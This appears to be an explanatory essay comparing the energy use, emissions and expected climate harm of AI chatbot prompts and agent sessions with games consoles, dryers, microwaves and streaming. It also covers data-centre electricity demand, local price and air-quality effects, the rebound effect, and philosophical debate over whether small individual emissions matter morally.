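Emissions figures for AI vary widely. A life-cycle study by the French company Mistral, quoted by Willison, gives 1.14 g for a 400-token answer from its chatbot. By that figure, an hour on the PlayStation 4 emits as much as 44 answers. By Google's figure of 0.033 g for a median Gemini prompt, the hour emits as much as about 1,500 prompts. Google's figure excludes training and is market-based. With Google's location-based carbon intensity, the equivalent falls to about 540 prompts.

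Mistral also reports 20,400 tonnes of emissions from training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months. Training emissions per answer fall as a model gives more answers, and a console's manufacturing emissions per hour of play fall the more it is used.

Including the energy used to develop AI models would probably not change the result for ordinary chat. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh per message with a share of development included, while 20 prompts would match an hour on a PlayStation 5 only if each used 10.8 Wh. Masley calculated an extreme case in which prompts exceed that figure. If 800,000 powerful chips, a high estimate of what Microsoft and OpenAI owned, each ran at 700 W all day while ChatGPT handled a billion prompts, each prompt would use 13.4 Wh. This calculation assigns every chip to ChatGPT, including any that trained models or served other customers, but omits cooling and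 the rest of the servers. The result is still far above any estimate for a typical answer.

### Average and added energy

Most energy figures are averages, calculated by dividing total energy by the amount of use. One more use can add much less energy than the average, because some equipment runs whether or not anyone needs it. *A Survey on Energy Consumption and Environmental Impact of Video Streaming* (Afzal, Mehran and colleagues, 2024) cites telecommunications companies whose traffic grew by 50% while their energy use rose by less than 1%. Cogent, which runs a large fibre-optic network, carried 38% more data and used less energy overall.

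AI servers also have a fixed part. In the traffic test by Luo and colleagues, the rise in the graphics chips' power divided by the rise in output gives the energy of each added token:

$$\frac{802 - 662\ \text{W}}{1{,}494 - 401\ \text{tokens/s}} \approx 0.13\ \text{J},$$

while the average at the higher level of traffic was 0.54 J. One extra question to a server that has room for it may add only a quarter of the average energy for the chips.

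That advantage disappears when demand keeps growing. Once the servers are full, the operator has to buy more, and each new one uses power while idle and takes energy to manufacture. The average is therefore the better guide to the energy use of a habit that millions of people share.

The distinction between total and added power also matters at home. Starting a game on a PlayStation 5 that is already showing its menu adds about 170 W, rather than the full 215 W it draws during play. The graphics card in Aachen drew 99 W more when generating text with qwen2.5:7b than when idle. The distinction matters much less for dryers, because nearly all of their energy goes into drying loads.

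### What the person would otherwise have done

The energy an activity adds also depends on what it replaces. Sony points out that gaming causes far lower emissions than going to the cinema, which it puts at 2.4 kg an hour, or 48 times its PlayStation 4 figure. The cinema figure comes from a 2012 study and includes travel, so the comparison is fair for someone who would have driven to a film, but someone who would have read a book at home saves nothing by playing a game instead. Hannah Ritchie's interactive tool *Does that use a lot of energy?* uses a figure of 1 Wh for an hour of reading on a Kindle, about as much as four median Gemini prompts.

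When AI is used for work, the alternative may be doing the same task more slowly without it. Couch's median agent session used an estimated 41 Wh, about what a 50 W laptop uses in 49 minutes. If the agent finishes the work that much sooner and the laptop is then turned off, the session uses no extra electricity overall. Hausfather's median session of 600 Wh would have to save 12 hours of laptop use to break even. But people often spend the time they save doing more work on the same computer, so its electricity use doesn't fall.

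In Please Engage's *I'm Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage*, a programmer reports that their gaming computer draws about 500 W more during demanding games than the Mac Studio they would otherwise use. Three hours of a flight simulator therefore add 1,500 Wh, compared with 1,300 Wh for Couch's day of coding. Because the 500 W is the difference between the two computers, it measures added use better than the gaming computer's total power would. But the flight simulator does not replace the coding, and the programmer acknowledges that both habits are new and increase electricity use.

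### Seconds of microwave use

Microwaves are popular in these comparisons because most people know roughly how long they use one. *MIT Technology Review* estimated that an answer from the largest Llama 3.1 model takes 6,706 J, which it compared to eight seconds of microwave use. This implies a microwave of about 840 W, whereas the 1,000 W microwave assumed elsewhere would use that much energy in 6.7 seconds. Ostrovsky describes 0.6 Wh as less than ten seconds of microwave use, which is true but cautious, since a 1,000 W microwave uses that much in 2.2 seconds.

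The conversion is sometimes wrong. Government Technology describes a tool that estimates 0.1841 Wh for an email written by Llama 3.3 70B and equates that to 0.12 seconds of microwave use. A microwave would have to draw about 5,500 W to use that much energy in 0.12 seconds. A 1,000 W microwave would take 0.66 seconds.

Expressing a prompt's energy use in seconds of microwave use shows how small it is, but doesn't account for how many prompts a person sends. The comparison also makes small amounts of energy seem even smaller, because people use microwaves for minutes at a time. The average American microwave uses about 340 Wh a day, roughly the energy of 1,400 median Gemini prompts.

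A total for mixed AI use can mislead in the other direction. *MIT Technology Review* described a day with 15 questions, ten images and three five-second videos, which used 2.9 kWh, enough to run a microwave for over three and a half hours. Masley broke this down into 29 Wh for the questions, 12 Wh for the images and 2,832 Wh for the videos. The videos account for 98% of the energy, and their figure is the least certain of the three. The questions and images used as much energy as about three minutes of microwave use.

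### Seconds of Netflix

Willison (2025) compared Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query with streaming. An early 2020 estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA) put an hour of Netflix at 120 to 240 Wh, so one query would use as much energy as 5 to 10 seconds of streaming. The IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) has since lowered the estimate to 77 Wh, which raises the equivalent to 16 seconds.

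The larger problem is the system boundary. According to the IEA, the viewer's device uses 72% of the energy, data transmission 23% and data centres only 5%. Altman's figure probably leaves out the user's phone or laptop. Data centres account for about 4 Wh of an hour of Netflix, and if the query figure covers only data centres, the comparison becomes

$$\frac{0.34\ \text{Wh}}{77\ \text{Wh} \times 0.05} \times 60\ \text{min} \approx 5\ \text{min}.$$

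A query therefore uses as much energy as 16 seconds of streaming if the television is counted, or five minutes if only the data centre is counted. The first figure is useful for comparing activities at home, though it should then also include the device used for the chatbot. The second is better for comparing the two online services.

The choice of device also changes the result. A 50-inch television uses about 100 times as much electricity as a smartphone. Google compares a Gemini prompt with nine seconds of television, counting only the 100 W television and leaving out the energy used for streaming.

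Estimates for streaming have varied even more than those for chatbots. The Shift Project, a French think tank, at first implied 6.1 kWh for an hour of Netflix, partly because it confused bits with bytes, and later corrected this to about 0.8 kWh. Afzal and colleagues list estimates of emissions for an hour of video that range from 36 g to 77 kg worldwide. Any comparison of AI with Netflix therefore depends on which streaming estimate is used.

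### Shares of daily electricity use

An average American household uses about 29 kWh of electricity a day. Ostrovsky calculates that it would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to increase this by 1%. With heavy agent use, two of Hausfather's average prompts are enough to add 1%, and a full day of such use, at 3.0 kWh, adds about 10%.

The result also depends on whether the comparison uses national or household electricity. In *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code*, Hunner calculates that Couch's 1,300 Wh day of coding is 3.7% of the average American's daily electricity use. That average is all the electricity generated in the United States divided by the population, or about 35 kWh per person per day. It is higher than the 29 kWh a whole household uses at home because it includes factories, shops and offices. The same day of coding is 4.5% of the household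 figure.

Neither percentage includes petrol, gas heating or food, so Hunner also converts the day of coding into emissions. It comes to about 700 g of carbon dioxide, or 1.6% of the average American's daily footprint, assuming that data centres use electricity that is 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average. Without that assumption, it would be about 480 g. Hunner puts a five-minute shower at 700 g, a beef burger at 5 kg and a one-way flight from San Diego to Chicago at 400 kg, but warns that these figures may be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large could change whether the shower or the day of coding causes more emissions, but the flight would still cause far more than either.

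## AI's total electricity demand and its local effects

Data centres together use a great deal of electricity, even though a single chatbot answer uses little, because they do far more than answer chatbot users. National and worldwide totals are in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kWh, roughly the amount 1.3 million American dryers use in a year.

### From prompts to terawatt-hours

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) multiplies a generous 1 Wh per query by 10 billion queries a day. That is about as many as all the internet searches in the world, and four times the number of prompts that ChatGPT reportedly handled in mid-2025. The result is

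$$10\ \text{billion} \times 1\ \text{Wh} \times 365 \approx 3.65\ \text{TWh a year},$$

less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

| What is counted | Electricity (TWh a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | IEA estimate |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | Up to about 155 | Worked back from the IEA's projection for 2030 |
| 10 billion queries a day | 3.65 | Hypothetical, at 1 Wh each |
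| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | 0.3 | 2.5 billion prompts a day at OpenAI's 0.34 Wh |

The IEA concludes that most of the planned computing capacity must be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business uses that public statistics do not show. None of the companies that publish a per-query figure has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses. Agents could take up much of that capacity. About 3.3 million people using agents as heavily as Hausfather would need 3.65 TWh a year, as much as the 10 billion daily queries.

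Dividing total electricity use by the number of users gives a misleading figure for any one person. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Sharing 155 TWh among them gives 155 kWh each, but someone who sends fifty median Gemini prompts a day uses 4.4 kWh a year. The average also includes electricity for training, corporate software and other people's agents. Totals are useful for planning power stations, but estimating one person's use requires knowing what that person does with AI.

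### What the IEA's totals cover

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use rose by 50% in AI-focused data centres, the IEA's term for sites with large numbers of specialised chips for training and running AI models. These sites also do work unrelated to chatbots, and other data centres handle services such as email and online banking.

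The IEA projects that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites would use about 465 TWh of that, more than three times as much as in 2025. They would account for about two thirds of the growth in data centres' electricity use, and conventional computing for the rest.

These figures are estimates, because most operators do not publish their electricity use. The IEA models how much power servers draw, based on the number that manufacturers ship. Its projection for 2030 depends on how many AI chips the industry can make and how quickly grids can connect new sites. Memory chips will be scarce until at least late 2027, and a new gas turbine can take five years to arrive.

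Ostrovsky writes that if recent growth continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts (100 billion watts) by the end of the decade. If they ran at 75% of that on average, which is typical of the largest data centres, they would use about 660 TWh a year. The IEA expects all American data centres to use only 426 TWh in 2030. The IEA's figure seems the better guide for the next few years because it allows for the shortages, but the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030.

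### Air conditioning, lighting and dryers

The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. Its data centres used 224 TWh in 2025, about 5% of the country's electricity. AI alone uses a few percent, according to Ostrovsky, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting.

Those are shares of national electricity use, so they are not directly comparable with the EIA's 5% for dryers and 7% for refrigerators, which are shares of household use. The Berkeley Lab estimate for gaming, 34 TWh or 2.4% of household use, implies that American homes use about 1,400 TWh a year. On that basis, dryers use about 70 TWh and refrigerators about 100 TWh, or 1.6% and 2.3% of national use.

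If AI-focused sites used the same share of data-centre electricity in the United States as they did worldwide, they used about 70 TWh there in 2025, the same as clothes dryers. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because many of the largest AI sites are American. With another year of 50% growth, AI would also overtake refrigerators.

### The worldwide emissions of video games

Video games cause emissions equivalent to about 62.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *Hot Games* (Hazas, Dalli and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturing the equipment causes more of these emissions than playing the games does.

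| Source of emissions | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Developing and publishing games | 8.8 |
| Manufacturing consoles, computers and monitors | 24.3 |
| Downloads | 4.7 |
| Playing on computers and consoles | 17.7 |
| Cloud gaming | 6.9 |
| Total | 62.5 |

Hazas and colleagues estimated the total from public data. For computers, they started with the 5.57 billion hours people played in 30 days on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. They multiplied the hours by an average power of 305 W and scaled the result up to a year, which gives 20.7 TWh. At the world average carbon intensity of 445 g per kWh, that is 9.2 million tonnes. The paper lists 9.8 million, so they probably used a slightly different carbon intensity.

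The estimate uses Sony's own figure for emissions from play on the PlayStation and assumes a third as much for the Xbox, which has sold a little over a third as many consoles. For manufacturing, it multiplies sales by the footprint of one typical product in each class. For gaming laptops, that product is a Dell with a footprint of 308 kg. Sony publishes no manufacturing figure for the PlayStation 5, so the estimate assumes 200 kg.

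The total leaves out games on phones, the electricity Nintendo's Switch consoles use during play, the servers behind online multiplayer games, and the disposal of old equipment. But the cloud gaming figure is probably too high, because it assumes that 400 million people each spend 4.5 hours a week on cloud games, the typical time for all console and PC gaming combined.

The emissions from play correspond to about 40 TWh of electricity at the world average carbon intensity. That is only slightly more than the Berkeley Lab researchers estimated for the United States alone, so at least one of the two studies is probably very inaccurate. An earlier forecast that Hazas helped to write was even further from the new total, putting gaming's emissions in 2030 at 432 to 570 million tonnes. The forecast was that high mostly because it used a much higher figure for the energy needed to send data over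 the internet than later studies found.

At the same carbon intensity, electricity for AI-focused data centres caused up to 69 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. This is close to the total for games, but it excludes making the chips and building the data centres. Without development and manufacturing, the total for games is about 29 million tonnes, less than half the AI figure. Ordinary chat is a small part of AI's emissions. Ten billion queries a day at 1 Wh each would cause about 1.6 million tonnes a year.

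### The rebound effect

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than efficiency has ever improved in any other use of energy. Total demand has still grown. Many writers attribute this to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, cancelling some or all of the saving. It is also called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's demand for coal.

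Economists express the rebound as a percentage of the expected saving. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy becomes 5% more efficient. The rebound is 30% at first, so energy use falls by 3.5% instead of the expected 5%. In the long run, the rebound is 50% and the reduction is only 2.5%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, energy use is higher than it would have been without the improvement, which is called backfire.

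The size of AI's rebound depends on how much AI people would have used if it had not become more efficient. Let $C$ be the electricity AI would have used in that case, $E$ the electricity for the same tasks after the improvement, and $A$ the electricity it actually used. The rebound is

$$R = \frac{A - E}{C - E}.$$

If the electricity used by AI-focused data centres in 2024 is set to 1, $A$ in 2025 is 1.5. This example assumes that all of it went to tasks that became ten times as efficient. If people would have used no more AI than the year before without the efficiency gain, $C$ is 1, $E$ is 0.1 and the rebound is 156%. If the number of tasks would have doubled anyway, $C$ is 2, $E$ is 0.2 and the rebound is 72%. Electricity use can therefore grow whether the efficiency gain increased energy use (backfire) or saved a good deal of it.

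Zero rebound would mean that the number of tasks would have grown fifteenfold in a year even if each task had still used as much energy as before. AI would then have needed about 1,500 TWh, more than all American homes use. No grid could have supplied that, so some of the growth must have depended on better efficiency.

There is some direct evidence that making AI more efficient increases its use. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, calls this rebound effect one of the best-supported mechanisms it considers. It cites Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose AI systems became much more efficient but used more electricity overall because the savings encouraged new uses. This is Meta's account of its own growth, and it does not separate the effect of lower costs from that of other changes.

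*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) adds that a direct rebound requires elastic demand, meaning that people buy a lot more when the price falls. It argues that demand for computing used to have limits, so efficiency could hold energy use down. Data centres' energy use before the AI boom supports that part of the argument. Between 2015 and 2022 their workload rose by 340%, while their energy use rose by only 20–70%, according to figures in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61–73%.

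The paper on reasoning AI also predicts that large efficiency gains in hardware and cooling will run out. The IEA agrees that chips are improving more slowly than before, though their performance per watt has risen by 30–40% a year over the past decade. Software has improved faster, with the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability halving roughly every eight months. Together these two trends would cut energy per task about fourfold a year, so much of the tenfold drop must come from other changes, such as smaller specialised models and better use of servers.

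Lower costs explain only part of the growth. Major AI providers reported that their active users had tripled in a year, and people are giving AI more demanding tasks. The IEA's rough estimates of energy use by the chips alone range from 0.05 Wh for a text answer by a mid-sized model to 50 Wh for an agent with reasoning. Ostrovsky attributes much of the growth to larger models, whose greater capability attracts more customers. Some of those customers would have come even if the price per token had not fallen.

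Demand may also reach a limit. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, warns against treating the Jevons paradox as a law. Organisations may have few further uses for cheap AI evaluations, or checking the results may cost more than the computing. The time people have to read answers limits demand for chat. Agents are less bound by this limit because they can run with nobody waiting, so demand for them may respond more strongly to lower costs.

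Household devices differ in the same way. A family with a more efficient dryer still has about the same amount of laundry, so most of the saving is likely to last. Games console manufacturers have used much of the efficiency gain to improve graphics, so the PlayStation 5 draws more power in new games than the PlayStation 4 did.

### Electricity prices

Data centres account for about 1.5% of world electricity demand, but as much as 20–30% in some states and cities where they cluster. The IEA examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States. Once complete, each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households. Nineteen of them are within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people.

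A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices. Where power stations and lines have spare capacity, it helps other customers pay for the existing equipment. The utility has to build more where supply is tight, and households may share the cost.

Data centres do not appear to have raised average state electricity prices up to 2025. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study, which found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Prices in states with the most data-centre demand, including Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, often rose by less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This does not prove that data centres lowered prices, because their owners may choose states where electricity is cheap and plentiful. State averages can also hide price increases in individual towns.

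More recent evidence is less reassuring. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to the construction of data centres. Wholesale prices are only part of a household bill, which also includes the cost of the grid.

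Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead. The operator pays power stations in advance to be available, and the payments depend on how much demand it expects. Texas also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less, in line with the national average. This suggests that market rules have a large effect on prices. But if forecasts of data-centre demand raised prices, plans for data centres contributed to the increase, even if many of them never open.

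Such forecasts are hard to get right. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record demand is 85 GW. About three quarters of the earlier requests came from data centres. Many of the projects will never be built, partly because developers file speculative applications.

The average American wholesale electricity price in the second quarter of 2026 was almost the same as a year earlier, according to a mid-year update from the IEA (2026), but prices could still have risen sharply in one region. The effect on household bills also depends on regulators, who can require data centres to pay for the lines and power stations they need.

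### On-site gas turbines

A developer can build a data centre in one or two years, but a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Some companies therefore plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from natural gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generators at data centres by 2030, mainly in the United States. They would supply 6–13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity.

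Many of the announced projects may never go ahead. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 planned power plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, three quarters of that capacity showed no sign of construction.

On-site gas is also expensive. Data centres aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, but a single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time, so supplying 1 GW reliably takes a total turbine capacity of 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more. At the lower end of that capacity range, the electricity costs $180 to $220 per MWh (1,000 kWh), while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power. The main reason to pay more is to open sooner, although the wait for turbines may cancel that advantage.

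Gas also affects emissions. Ostrovsky puts the non-renewable share of data centres' electricity at about 65% in 2026, up from 60% in 2020, compared with 57% for the American grid. The gap is small, and it doesn't measure the difference in carbon intensity because non-renewable energy includes nuclear power, which emits very little.

The IEA projects that emissions from all data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

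### Air quality in Memphis

The best-known case of local pollution is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built a data centre called Colossus 1 and trained Grok 4. To open it quickly, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen asthma and other respiratory diseases.

Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers analysed the air around the site for *TIME* magazine in 2025 and found that nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods spiked after xAI installed the turbines. The timing and location make the turbines a likely cause, but a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other causes, such as traffic or weather. It also does not measure how many people became ill.

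The Memphis result does not apply to data centres in general, because many get their electricity from the grid or are far from densely populated areas. The pollution depends on the choice of generator, its pollution controls and its distance from homes, so it is not an unavoidable result of running AI.

### Which effects household appliances also have

Household appliances also increase the demand for power stations. The IEA lists appliances, air conditioning, heat pumps and electric cars among the causes of rising world demand, alongside industry and data centres. In 2025 data centres added about 70 TWh, or 8% of the growth in world demand. Their share is much larger in the United States, where the IEA expects them to cause almost half of the growth in demand up to 2030.

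Appliances can raise prices too, because many people use them at the same time. During the heatwaves of June 2026, the gap between midday and evening electricity prices reached $600 per MWh in several European markets. Air conditioners contribute to such evening peaks, as do dryers run after work. A data centre that runs steadily day and night makes fuller use of power stations and lines, so each kWh it uses may strain the grid less than a kWh used at the peak.

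The electricity demand of AI training can change sharply within a second. The IEA describes a group of servers whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW (million watts) in a quarter of a second, as if 13,000 clothes dryers had started at once. Households almost never switch on so many appliances at the same instant. Operators of AI data centres are installing batteries to absorb these swings.

Electric appliances also cause air pollution when power stations burn fuel to run them, and a gas hob releases nitrogen dioxide directly into the kitchen. But appliances' electricity demand is spread across the grid and changes slowly as people replace old machines. A data centre can add a large demand in one place within months, and may need its own gas turbines to meet it. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, with as much demand as about 78,000 dryers running at once.

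## Whether one person's small energy use matters morally

AI-focused data centres caused up to 69 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, but a short chatbot answer adds only about a tenth of a gram. Long before chatbots, philosophers were arguing about whether it is wrong to add so little. Since 2005 their usual example has been driving a car that burns a lot of petrol for pleasure. The same arguments apply to prompts, console games and laundry.

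### The Sunday drive

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) considers a series of moral principles that might forbid driving for pleasure, and concludes that none of them obliges individuals to reduce their emissions.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the drive does not violate the most obvious principle against it, that people should not cause harm, because it causes none. *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains the reasoning with the example of a flood 35 years from now. The drive is not necessary for the flood, which would happen anyway, and it is not sufficient, because it could not produce a flood by itself.

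Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an act can fail both tests and still be a cause. Suppose five people are pushing a car with a passenger locked inside off a cliff, when three would be enough, and a sixth joins in. The sixth push counts as a cause because that person intends harm and is doing something unusual. Someone who drives for fun intends no harm and does what millions of others do. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after torrential rain.

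*It's Not My Fault* still allows that skipping the drive may be morally better, and that people may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks individuals have a duty to get their governments to act on climate change.

### Expected harm

Most replies don't rely on identifying a particular victim. Nobody can trace a flood to one car trip, but people often judge risky acts without knowing how they will turn out. They can use expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's badness multiplied by its probability.

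The philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. Avram Hiller, in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, uses this estimate to calculate 0.43 person-hours of serious harm per kilogram of emissions. A 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kg, which gives

$$14.1\ \text{kg} \times 0.43\ \text{h/kg} \approx 6\ \text{person-hours}.$$

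Hiller compares the drive to leaving someone stranded for an afternoon, which most people would agree is wrong. If a life is 25,000 days and an afternoon is a quarter of a day, the drive is also equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining someone's life.

The same rate can be applied to electricity. At the US average of 341 g per kWh, which Hausfather uses, a chatbot answer that takes 0.31 Wh causes about a sixth of a second of expected harm. Playing a new game for an hour on a PlayStation 5 causes just under two minutes.

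These figures may be far too high. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, summarises a tentative estimate that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world does little about climate change, and by about half a year if its response is moderately strong. Nolt's estimate of one or two people is equivalent to 68 to 137 years of life on Hiller's definition. Unlike Broome, Nolt counts severe suffering as well as shortened lives, but that may not explain a gap of at least tenfold.

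Hiller also answers the objection that climate change will happen whatever one person does. Some harm is already certain, but more emissions make it worse. One driver's carbon dioxide is no different from anyone else's, so if one person's emissions caused no harm, nobody's would, and the total harm would have no cause.

### Thresholds

Hiller's calculation spreads harm evenly over emissions, but harm may jump at certain thresholds. A sea wall, for example, holds until the water reaches the top. If most emissions fall between thresholds, most drives make no difference.

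Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) deals with this problem using the example of buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers it. A customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold should therefore expect to cause

$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$$

extra chicken to be killed, the same as if every purchase counted.

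AI companies buy servers in a similar way. If a company installs a new machine for every billion extra prompts, one prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the purchase of a machine that serves a billion prompts, so its expected effect is one prompt's share of the machine. Hiller applies the same reasoning to the climate. Because nobody knows where the thresholds are, expected harm is close to proportional to emissions.

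Kagan also claims that there must always be a threshold, since many acts could not do harm together if none of them made a difference. Julia Nefsky disputed this in a reply the same year. Suppose a thousand people each raise a victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. At some step the victim may start to report more pain, but it does not follow that the pain felt any worse at that step, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If there is no step at which the harm gets worse, no one person's act has any chance of making it worse.

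This objection is more serious for some kinds of harm than for others. There is no exact point at which it becomes too hot to work comfortably, but whether someone drowns in a flood is not vague, so Kagan's reasoning still applies to many of the worst effects of climate change.

Mark Bryant Budolfson, who argues against both Broome and Sinnott-Armstrong, defends the familiar idea that nobody has to do something they know to be burdensome and futile. But this excuses drivers only if they know that staying at home would be futile. Hiller answers that they cannot know this, and that it is not enough for the drive to be probably harmless.

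### The dispute over "joyguzzling"

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018) defends the original conclusion against these and other replies. "Joyguzzling" is their word for driving a gas guzzler for fun. They argue that people are not morally required to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas for enjoyment, though refraining may be virtuous. They also argue that anyone who wants to link a single act to climate harm has to deal with the "fiendish complexity of the causal pathways" between emissions and extreme weather (quoted in Improbable Research, *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018).

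Broome replied in *Against Denialism* (2019) that this complexity counts against them. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change now can lead to very different weather later. Broome expects the drive to make the world's weather entirely different after a few decades. Typhoons will form at other times and places, and other people will catch cholera. Some people who would have died will live, and others will die instead.

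These changes are about as likely to be good as bad, so they alone give no reason to stay at home. The reason to stay at home is that warming makes harm slightly more likely on average. Like Hiller, Broome adds that if no single emission did any expected harm, all of them together would do none.

Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's “Against Denialism”*, objects that this argument also leads to implausible conclusions. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so by Broome's reasoning people should skip a breath whenever they comfortably can. Staying at home also changes the weather, so it too would do expected harm.

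Neither objection seems decisive. The carbon in a person's breath comes from food, which plants made using carbon recently taken from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to warming. Bakshi says that Broome cannot use this reply because Broome cares only about expected harm. But expected harm depends on the net carbon dioxide an act adds to the air. Staying at home alters the weather, as every act does, but it doesn't add the warming that the drive would.

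Bakshi's examples show that a rule against every act with any expected harm would be absurd. Playing the clarinet makes someone breathe harder and eat slightly more, and growing the extra food causes some emissions. Nobody thinks that makes playing the clarinet wrong, so the size of the harm has to matter, along with what the act is good for.

Skjerve and Lavik (2019) also disagree with Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, but set aside arguments about whether joyguzzling makes people less virtuous or sets a bad example. They write that the real reason for wanting people to pollute less is to minimise the harm from global warming. If so, it helps to know how much harm a given use of energy does.

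### The expected cost in dollars

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in money. *The focus on emissions*, part of Broome's essay for an online textbook on utilitarianism, treats these estimates as a rough starting point for comparing action on climate change with other ways of doing good.

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes $190 of harm. Its estimates ranged from $120 to $340 depending on how much weight it gave to future harm. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that produced shared estimates for federal agencies and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from its decisions, but this change in policy doesn't affect whether the estimate is right.

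At 341 g per kWh, the expected harm from a kilowatt-hour is

$$0.341\ \text{kg} \times \$0.19\ \text{per kg} \approx 6.5\ \text{cents}.$$

| Use | Electricity | Emissions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot answer | 0.31 Wh | 0.11 g | 0.002 cents |
| Fifty answers a day for a year | 5.7 kWh | 1.9 kg | 37 cents |
| One hour of a new game on a PlayStation 5 | 0.215 kWh | 73 g | 1.4 cents |
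| A year of drying in a typical US household | 770 kWh | 263 kg | $50 |
| Hausfather's year of agent use | 1,100 kWh | 375 kg | $71 |
| Hiller's 25-mile drive | – | 14.1 kg | $2.70 |

The drive does as much expected harm as about 130,000 chatbot answers. Hausfather's agents do the same expected harm as 27 such drives, but estimates of that harm range from $26 to $143 because the agents' energy use is so uncertain. According to The Climate Brink, running the same agents on largely clean power would cut their emissions by about 90%, which would lower the central estimate to about $7.

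The dollar figures are hard to reconcile with Hiller's ruined afternoon. At 0.43 person-hours per kilogram, emitting about 1,400 tonnes does harm equal to the loss of one life. At a social cost of carbon of $190 per tonne, that harm is valued at about $265,000. Unless a life is worth only that much, either Nolt's estimate is too high or the social cost of carbon is too low.

Broome gives a reason to distrust the social cost of carbon. The EPA values lives by what people are willing to pay to protect them and does not adjust for differences in wealth. Poor people can pay less, so their deaths add less to the total, even though many of the people most exposed to climate change are poor. Broome proposes counting healthy years of life instead, since a healthy year is worth about the same to everyone.

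The calculation covers only the climate effect of the electricity. It leaves out the nitrogen dioxide from gas turbines in Memphis, any rise in the neighbours' electricity bills, and the emissions from making chips, consoles and dryers. It also leaves out training. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh per message includes a share of development, and using it raises the climate cost of an answer from 0.002 to 0.004 cents.

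A low total may not settle the matter for someone who cares about justice as well as total harm. As *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?* explains, Broome holds that emitting greenhouse gases is normally unjust because it harms people. On this view, the emissions are not excused even if the user gains more than the victims lose, because the victims get none of the gain. Broome's remedy is to offset emissions by paying for an equal amount of greenhouse gas to be removed from the air or kept out of it. Someone who gets fifty chatbot answers a day would need to offset 1.9 kg a year.

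### Two errors and a price test

In *Universalizability Done Right*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes two opposite mistakes. The "rounding to zero fallacy" is ignoring small harms that add up to a large one. The "total cost fallacy" is treating any act that contributes to a large harm as if it were a catastrophe in itself.

It is a mistake to treat a prompt's climate effect as zero, because small harms add up. The IEA's hypothetical 10 billion queries a day, at 1 Wh each, would do about $240 million of expected harm a year, even though each query would do less than a hundredth of a cent. It is also a mistake to refuse to ask a chatbot for a recipe because of AI's total energy use. AI-focused data centres used up to 155 TWh in 2025, which did up to $10 billion of harm at the same rate per kilowatt-hour, but the recipe accounts for about 0.002 cents of it.

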